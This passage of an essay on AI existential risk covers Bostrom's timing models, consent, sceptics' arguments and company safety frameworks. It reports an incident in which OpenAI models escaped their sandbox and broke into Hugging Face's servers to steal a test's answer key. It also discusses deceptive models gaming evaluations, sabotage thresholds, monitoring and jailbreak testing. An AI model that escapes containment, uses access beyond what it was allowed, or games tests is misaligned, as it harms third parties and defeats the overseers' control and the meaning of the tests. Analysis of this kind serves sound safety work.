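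Few people would want to launch at such odds if waiting could improve them, and most of Bostrom's paper is about how long to wait. In his basic timing model, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe at a steady rate *r*. People should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

If research cuts the risk by a tenth every year, this comes to about 19 percent. They should then wait a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and eight months if it starts at 20 percent. In the model, slow progress in safety weakens the case for waiting, because people would die while the risk barely fell.

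A later version splits the wait into the time before AGI exists and the time after. Researchers have to study weaker systems until AGI is built, when they can study AGI itself and use it to help them. Bostrom therefore expects rapid progress for weeks or months after that, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. This makes a pause most valuable just after someone has built AGI and before anyone uses it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to hurry to that point and then pause for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's complaint that a pause in 2023 would have come too early rests on similar reasoning.

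The advice to hurry depends on being able to pause once AGI is close. Bostrom notes that a leading company could pause by using up its lead, but leads are now only months long, and racing towards AGI wouldn't lengthen them. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as work moving to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban becoming permanent. For such reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

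His model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year, so that the average person has 40 years left. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people aren't old. At that rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay, less than a third of the number the model implies.

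### Whose future counts

Häggström was shocked that Bostrom had left out future generations, because Bostrom had argued in 2003 that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely and we count everyone who might ever live. In a note introducing the new paper online, Bostrom wrote that he had left that perspective out to keep the length down and that an analysis of it "might never get done". He added that anyone who wanted the best date all things considered would have to consider other factors. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom publish a reckless conclusion without having to defend it.

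The omission changes the answer a great deal. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, asks what is best for humanity's survival. On this view, the risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, destroys humanity in the meantime. That is far less likely than a given person dying in that time. The table compares the two views, using Bostrom's figures for existing people and an invented 0.1 percent annual risk of extinction from other causes.

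| Risk at the start | Yearly cut in the risk from safety work | Best wait for existing people | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 170 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 8 years |

The faster safety work reduces the risk, the closer the two views are. If research could halve the risk every year, someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who cares about all future people would both want to wait, and would disagree by only a few years about how long.

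Jones found that giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects health. With a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't affect health. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 percent to 91 percent, because longer lives benefit every later generation and, in this version, make the population grow faster. But the second result assumes that if we reject AI now, the death rate will stay the same forever. If a safer AI is possible later, a long future is a reason to wait for it.

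One can defend Bostrom's choice to consider only people alive now on practical grounds. Governments rarely plan for people who will be born in a thousand years, and even Häggström calls arguments about the distant future an impractical detour when AI might kill people alive now. But many living people want humanity to continue after them, and an analysis that considers only the length and quality of their lives leaves that out.

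### When slower is better than now or never

Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and two years of safety work would halve it, in line with Amodei's hopes for a slowdown. With Jones's figures for fast growth, halved deaths and a risk aversion of 2, never using AI is worth 325, using it immediately is worth 366, and using it after two years is worth 408. The three options rank in the same order in Bostrom's basic model.

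The delay would be worthwhile even if it achieved much less. In Jones's model, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 20 percent to 19.5 percent. In Bostrom's, it has to lower the risk to 16 percent, or to about 19 percent if the calculation uses the real death rate. If two years of research couldn't lower a 20 percent risk of extinction by even one percentage point, it would be hard to believe the companies' claim that the risk depends on how carefully people build AI.

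Slower development is better when the danger is substantial and the extra time reduces it. If the risk is already very small, there is little left to reduce, and people die while researchers reduce it. If the risk is above the acceptable limit and nothing can lower it, the right choice is never to build. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to Jones's model, but an error in his code affected the results he first published. His 2025 correction found that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

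These models also assume that one decision-maker controls the timing for the whole world, so they support a delay by all the leading developers much more strongly than a delay by any single company. The form such a delay might take became a practical question in the autumn of 2026.

### Who may take the gamble

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out the patient's consent, which every hospital requires. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) instead describes a family in a taxi whose driver offers to jump the gap in a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible family would refuse. But the driver at least asked, and Häggström points out that Sam Altman has asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

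Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He does not think everyone must agree, because no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto, and because medical consent was never meant for decisions that affect a whole society. In *Full speed ahead!* he suggests "a solid majority of the world's population" as a minimum, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

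Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people endanger others all the time without asking. Anyone who drives to work might run somebody over, so imposing a risk of death can't be wrong in itself, and the argument has to be about numbers. That is a good answer to someone who would forbid any risk at all, but it works less well for a risk of 10 percent. Drivers also need licences, follow traffic laws that voters can change, and face roughly the same risks they impose on others.

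The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for advanced AI, and gave his own as 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be less than half, and several companies each release more than one model a year.

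People also have good reasons to set different limits on acceptable risk. Bostrom points out that someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose and less time to wait, and should generally want superintelligence sooner than someone young and comfortable. Binder adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be best for humanity. A founder might gain centuries of life, a fortune and a place in history, while other people bear most of the risk. Even if Altman and Amodei estimate the risk perfectly and act in good faith, others might choose a different level of risk.

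There is little sign of agreement so far. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose slower, 38 percent faster and 27 percent the current speed. In the 2026 panel, only 42 percent of the general public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 57.5 percent of the experts. Neither question was about whether people would accept a chance of extinction in exchange for longer lives, and no country has put that question to its voters.

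## 2023 to 2026: the case that the danger is overstated

Many people who know AI well think the chance of extinction isn't worth worrying about, and if they're right, asking voters to accept it makes no sense. Some expect that current methods won't produce dangerous abilities, or that AI will spread slowly enough for people to stay in control. Others think the warnings help the companies more than the public.

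### Missing abilities and safer designs

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a simple mathematical reason for doubting language models. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a small chance, *e*, of sending the answer somewhere it can't come back from. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens turns out right is then

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has almost none. LeCun concluded that these models would never carry out long plans, and that AI needed a different design built around an internal model of how the world works.

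A model can recover from a mistake if it runs a test, sees it fail and tries something else, but the formula assumes that it can't. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI models got out of their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. They exploited a previously unknown flaw, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, and reached Hugging Face two days after they began to escape. They could not have done this if their errors had simply piled up.

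Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, had written a year earlier that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He expected bigger models to keep inventing facts and reasoning badly. His forecast of what AI could do was wrong, and by 2026 a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem. But Marcus also signed the pause letter, because he worried about people giving power to unreliable systems. The models that attacked Hugging Face fit that worry well, since they were skilled enough to break into a company but could not be relied on to do the task they were given.

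Someone can believe that language models are a dead end and still think AI is dangerous. One expert surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all!" Another complained about people who assume that the warnings are only about language models. Both could be right, since whatever replaces these models might be more dangerous.

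LeCun also argues that machines would have no desire to dominate unless somebody built it in. He thinks people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals. He proposes machines that would pursue objectives people set and be unable to override their guardrails. He has compared worrying about superintelligence now to asking engineers in 1930 how to make jet aircraft safe. They couldn't have answered, but later engineers made jets very safe by building them and fixing what went wrong.

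The point about domination doesn't address the instrumental convergence argument, in which a system seeks power because power is useful for its task. The comparison with jets is better, because most technologies did become safe that way. But even the worst crashes killed only hundreds of people, and engineers could study the wreckage. LeCun has to assume that people will also survive the first serious failures of advanced AI. If language models could never become dangerous, researchers would have plenty of time to develop his safer design. Now that the models can do much more than he expected, and the leading companies are still building them, it is less clear that his design would be ready before language models become dangerous.

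Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, finds the usual thought experiments incoherent because they involve a machine that can outwit everyone but can't see that people don't want to die for the sake of its goal. In a 2019 essay for The New York Times, she argued that human intelligence can't be separated from common sense, emotions and desires.

Language models have partly proved her right, because they picked up a lot of common sense along with their other abilities. But a model can understand what people want and still not do it. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the test's instructions told the models to use only "the intended method", but they went after the answer key anyway.

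There are good reasons not to draw broad conclusions from this one incident. David Spies, whose analysis the blog quotes, found that the test could fail a model for breaking in by a route the designers hadn't planned, even though the model couldn't know which route they meant. Stealing the answers was the surest way to a good score. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suspects that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the attack can't show that such training fails. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Samuel Hammond distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a true "rogue AI", which has left its developer's servers and is working to evade human control. He puts these models in the first group. So the sceptics have lost much of the argument about what AI can do, but whether people can control it is still an open question.

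### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will take decades to arrive, though they don't expect its abilities to stop growing. They also argue that people can keep control of AI without solving alignment. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which transformed society.

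They divide progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, often while companies reorganise and governments rewrite laws. A breakthrough in the laboratory speeds up only the first stage. Electric generators brought almost no gain in productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around production lines and train workers differently. By August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of working hours.

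Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in Epic's own tests but then missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators want proof before they trust the next tool. Developers also need real-world failures to learn from. AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on roads. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra says this causes delays because developers must wait for the data and people may not want to be test subjects.

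Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also has power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that it will get power, so they try to give it good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit its power. They say companies can restrict a system to the data and tools its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, install automatic cut-offs and extend its authority gradually. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ran through traffic or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A system might behave well only until it had more power, but Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

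They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning one whose true probability may be zero. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is different because no measurement can reveal whether it is coming. The distinction is a good argument for research, but a poor one for giving the danger a low priority in the meantime. If astronomers had been unable to take more measurements, governments would have had to plan for a 2 percent chance.

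The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes this last point and five others in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The others include the claims that AI will diffuse slowly, that there are speed limits on its progress, and that it can be controlled without being aligned.

Slow diffusion protects people only from harms that depend on diffusion. A criminal can use a new model the day it comes out, without retraining staff or redesigning a factory. An AI company can use its own model even sooner. Much AI research takes place on computers, where a failed experiment doesn't hurt anyone, so the delays that held up self-driving cars apply less there. The attack on Hugging Face happened before any customer was involved, although Narayanan and Kapoor had written that risks come mainly from deployment rather than development. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face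 incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the attack began during internal tests in which the models had reduced safeguards and were driven mainly by a research model.

In other ways the attack fits their account. OpenAI deactivated the research model and paused training, much as they predicted that a company would shut down and redesign a badly behaved system. But OpenAI took days to notice. The models had gained internet access by exploiting weaknesses in OpenAI's own infrastructure, and keeping a capable system away from power requires security that the system can't defeat.

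Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that people shouldn't agree with them because GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that summer, was disappointing, or disagree if a breakthrough came the next day. So AI's impressive mathematical results in 2026 don't refute their thesis. They have made some predictions that events could refute, for example that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

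They also think recursive self-improvement wouldn't produce superintelligence, because a system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. In a footnote, however, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position, arguing that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a sudden takeoff. Progress could still be fast enough to strain laws and institutions that take decades to change.

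### Resilience or restriction

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted half of the thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Narayanan and Kapoor described where he agreed and disagreed in a reply published before the July attack. Thompson thought the economy looked as it would if AI were a normal technology. American unemployment was below five percent, and employment and wages were rising in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. But he worried about abilities that surprise even a model's developers, and thought these might justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products.

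In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can use AI without waiting for others to adopt it. They still oppose trying to keep powerful AI from most people. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but the methods for building AI are widely known. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by months. Restrictions would therefore delay access by only a few months unless governments went much further and controlled which models and research people could publish. In the 1990s, the American government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of these restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

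They want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Automated tools for finding software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years. Attackers could use these tools freely, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used the tools to fix them. Governments could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI.

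Hugging Face's experience gives this some support. Safeguards required by the Trump administration blocked its staff from using the best American models to investigate the attack, so they used a Chinese open-weight model. The episode became a popular argument for open models, but Astral Codex Ten notes that the Chinese model only examined the records afterwards, played no part in the defense, and failed to identify OpenAI as the source.

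Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended, and that the American government's efforts to improve resilience have been "underwhelming". Even a few months to prepare could therefore be valuable, and they accept that testing models before release might give defenders some time. A more serious problem is that resilience helps only if somebody is left to recover. A hospital can restore its files after a cyberattack, and a country can rebuild after an epidemic, but nobody could undo an existential catastrophe. Resilience is a better answer to misuse than to loss of control, so the case for relying on it depends on loss of control being as unlikely as they believe.

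### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, has argued that stories about all-powerful machines draw attention away from the companies that already hold power over people. On this view, officials who spend time on superintelligence have less time for problems such as biased hiring software and faked videos. A respondent to the survey reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" rather than evil AI.

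Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this in three survey experiments, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. They recruited more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. They then rated how much various dangers worried them. Those who read about catastrophe worried more about it, but they did not worry less about present harms. Across the experiments, people were already more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

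The result is strong evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes, it doesn't settle what happens to research funding or regulators' attention. An agency with twenty inspectors still has to decide where to send them. The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure well-documented social and environmental harms. Testing this would require comparing budgets and officials' time before and after the warnings became prominent in 2023.

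Such a study would also have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of ChatGPT. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. It finds it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT attracted the money and that rapid development then made more people afraid. It grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but they could do that just as easily by talking about cures for cancer. Amodei complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI's opportunities, not its risks, drove many political decisions in 2025 and 2026. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, present harms were by then competing for attention more with hopes of economic growth than with fears of extinction.

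Specialists also don't divide neatly into those who worry about the present and those who worry about the future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of risk, the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. Dangerous AI capabilities tied for fourth at 21.6 percent. Many of these risks overlap. Requiring companies to secure their models against theft, for example, would protect people from ordinary criminals today and might make it harder for a future model to escape.

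### Who profits from fear

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. A licence that costs a few million dollars would be a minor expense for Google but could put a start-up out of business. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests.

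Others suspect that the warnings are hype, because investors who hear that a product might end the world may conclude that it must be worth a great deal. When news of the OpenAI models' behaviour spread in July 2026, one social media user told Platformer's writer that it was "basically a marketing pitch". Quartz had called the timing of Amodei's essay "marketing-grade", because Anthropic updated Claude on the day he published it. That coincidence means little, since AI companies update their products often.

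Regulatory capture and hype would leave different evidence. A company attempting capture would ask for rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, and would fight the rules that hurt it most. There is some evidence of this. The licences that Altman proposed in 2023 would have exempted the models OpenAI was selling. Platformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for restrictions on open models, although Amodei says Anthropic does not want to ban them as a category. But OpenAI joined Google and Meta in opposing California's first major AI safety bill in 2024, which is hard to explain if OpenAI simply wanted heavy regulation.

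Evidence that the warnings were hype would include louder warnings when a company needed money, or private messages in which executives admitted they didn't believe the warnings. OpenAI's early emails are evidence against hype, since Brockman had no reason to expect investors to read his warning to Musk about a race that could destroy the world. Altman then played down the danger as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and a long essay he published in September 2024 didn't mention extinction.

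If fear sold AI in general, other companies would presumably use it too. But Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". The same year, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, compared the technology to a microwave oven. This counts against an industry-wide plot, though fear may still help some companies. Nvidia can sell chips whatever people believe about AGI, whereas a young AI company has to convince people that its future models will be worth enormous sums. Anthropic also competes for staff and customers by promising to be careful, which matters more if people think AI is dangerous.

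The attack on Hugging Face is a better test of the marketing theory than any speech. It brought in law enforcement and showed customers that OpenAI had lost control of its models. The blogger Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that a company wouldn't invent an incident that made it pause training, though he said he would have to admit he was wrong if OpenAI had needed to rearrange its computers anyway. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks OpenAI might benefit slightly from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but he doubts that any such benefit outweighs the damage.

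Many warnings came from people with no commercial reason to give them. Turing and Wiener gave theirs decades before there was an AI industry, Altman wrote his before he helped found OpenAI, and Hinton gave up his job at Google. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that two former Anthropic safety researchers said publicly in September 2026 that existential threats were getting too little attention. These examples show that people can sincerely believe in the danger, but sincere people are often wrong, so the examples are not evidence that the belief is correct.

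The sceptics also have financial interests. Ng runs a fund that builds AI start-ups, and LeCun worked for Meta when it was giving away models that a licensing law might have restricted. Nvidia, which organised a public letter defending open models in July 2026, sells more chips when more people build AI. A financial motive can't be enough to prove someone wrong, because both sides have one and they can't both be wrong about whether the danger is real.

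A company's motive to exaggerate can make its warnings worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't by itself make them evidence of safety. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI is an existential danger at 10 percent, based on other evidence, and thinks a company would issue warnings 90 percent of the time if the danger were real. If the company would warn just as often when there was no danger, the estimate stays at 10 percent. If it would warn only 45 percent of the time when there was no danger, the estimate rises to 18 percent. The warnings would lower the estimate only if the company were more likely to issue them when AI was safe. So someone who thinks the companies are cynical should ignore their warnings and judge the danger by the arguments and the behaviour of the models.

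### Guardrails a sceptic can accept

Narayanan and Kapoor call some measures "no regret" policies because they would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. Other measures would help in one case and do harm in the other, which makes compromise difficult. The table gives the two authors' view of each group.

| Measures | If AI is a normal technology | If AI could become an uncontrollable superintelligence |
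|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early-warning systems, research on risks | Help | Help |
| Open model releases, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Help, by spreading power and giving defenders good tools | Could make it harder to control |
| Licences to build powerful AI, bans on open-weight models | Do harm, by concentrating power and creating single points of failure | Might help to contain it |

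The first row includes much of what the worried side wants. A company required to report incidents promptly would have to disclose a sandbox escape, and legally protected staff could disclose it if the company didn't. Sceptics can support such rules to address ordinary accidents and fraud. The rules would also give them evidence about whether serious loss of control ever happens, which is what the two sides disagree about.

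Most sceptics can also accept laws against particular harms. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend each other's work, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about misinformation, deepfakes or lost jobs. The two also rank voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention, since it restricts companies only briefly. Marcus would go further. In 2023 he asked the Senate for a new agency to oversee AI.

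Narayanan and Kapoor have been working with the *AI 2027* team on a joint statement of what the two groups agree on. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that even the easy measures would be hard to carry out, and that if governments can't manage those, there is little hope for the radical ones. They wrote that by mid-2026 the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers.

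## 2023 to 2026: the companies' own safety rules

With little law to follow, the leading companies wrote their own rules, called safety frameworks. In a safety framework, a company names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises not to train or release a model that has the ability without certain safeguards. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic adopted the first one that September, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

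A threshold is meant to settle in advance when a company should take stricter precautions, a question OpenAI had left open in early 2023. People who disagree about the danger can also agree on a threshold, since someone who thinks models will never help terrorists loses nothing by accepting a rule that applies only if models do.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would say which risks it considered intolerable and, in the extreme, commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risk down. But each company set its own thresholds, and none faced a penalty for missing the deadline. More than a year after the Paris summit, reviewers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026)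 were still urging two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), to publish a full framework.

### From a test to a decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use one capable of catastrophic damage.

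Anthropic had to apply an earlier version of this rule in May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4. It gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had the model with its safeguards removed. According to the system card, the safety report published with the model, the plans scored 25 percent on average without Claude and 63 percent with it, about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic's analysis suggested that scores up to 2.8 times as high kept the risk acceptable, and that scores 5 or more times as high would add significant danger.

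The model had passed narrowly, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic decided that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate AI programs that block dangerous questions and answers, and better protection against theft of the model's weights. The safeguards therefore applied unless Anthropic could show that the model was safe without them.

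The safeguards also need testing. Anthropic pays outside bounty hunters to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system for finding them. Anthropic compared the system with the bounty hunters who attacked its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. It wanted the system to find at least as much as all of them combined, and reported in October that the system had done so.

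The same company chose the test, set the limits, interpreted the result and made the decision. Anthropic has sometimes caught its own mistakes. In 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy, and its policy page still lists the problems it found (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, saying the old schedule had led to rushed work.

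### Three frameworks compared

The leading companies' frameworks are broadly similar, but they differ on what counts as a warning sign of losing control and on what the company must do in response. OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law.

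| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Current text** | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
| **Thresholds closest to loss of control** | AI systems in trusted positions that could commit sabotage; automated research that doubles the pace of AI progress | AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" level | Misalignment and automated AI research, treated as one area |
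| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
| **Who checks from outside** | At least one reviewer, if a model crosses the research threshold and the public report leaves out important evidence | Outside testers, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and they are available | Little required outside review |
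| **If safeguards fall short** | No automatic stop; Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the risk | No release at "High"; no further development at "Critical" | No wide release until the body approves a written case for safety |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the strictest rule about stopping. If a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if it works as a superhuman research scientist or has made AI progress about five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. A company whose research was going three times as fast as normal would have passed Anthropic's threshold but might still be well short of OpenAI's. The framework also lists abilities such as hiding skills during tests and undermining safeguards, but OpenAI only studies these and does not require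 safeguards for them.

Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closer to the danger that Bostrom and Carlsmith described. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could secretly make a later global catastrophe much more likely if they had that goal. Anthropic thinks the threshold applies first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with evidence about its own safety.

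Testing for this is harder than testing for knowledge of biology. A model that can explain how to grow a pathogen will usually do so if the testers ask well, but a deceptive model would have an incentive to behave well during tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore draws on several kinds of evidence, including the company's experience with earlier models and its monitoring of how staff use the current ones. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is useful for finding errors but is hardly independent.

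Anthropic has no equivalent of OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack alone wouldn't be catastrophic enough. OpenAI's threshold has already mattered. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level. The company paused training its most capable models the following month.

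Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives the least detail about who is responsible. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, considers the new version an improvement overall but finds its section on governance thin. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers could not tell which body at Google could stop a release against the wishes of senior executives. Who has the final say is clearer at OpenAI, but not very reassuring, because leaders can override the safety group. Google does say it will "aim to share information" with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety, in the words of its announcement of an earlier version (Google DeepMind, 2025).

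### The superalignment team

A framework can require safeguards that nobody has invented yet. In July 2023, OpenAI said that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". It set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to find one within four years. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, then run it on a lot of computing power to work out how to align stronger systems.

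OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be spent over the four years. Few safety promises included a number, but this one was less generous than it sounded because the company was growing fast. If its computing power doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be just over 1 percent of the total by 2027.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, saying this would integrate their work more deeply. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and never gave it anything close to the promised share. Outsiders couldn't check this because OpenAI didn't publish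 how it divided its computing power.

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left that August for Anthropic, where Leike had gone in May. OpenAI also created a safety and security committee of its board, which Altman sat on until September 2024, and a small "mission alignment" team, which it disbanded in February 2026. These had different jobs from the team they followed. A committee can delay a release until researchers solve a problem, but it can't do the research.

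OpenAI continued to do alignment research, and spreading specialists around a company can put them closer to the models that need their attention. But it gave up the separate team and guaranteed resources that were meant to protect long-term work from the demands of the next product. The team's four years would have ended in July 2027, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence suggests the problem was at least as hard as the team expected.

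### The promises change

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and planned to deal with political manipulation through its rules for users instead. Two years earlier, Altman had said manipulation might be a reason to require a licence.

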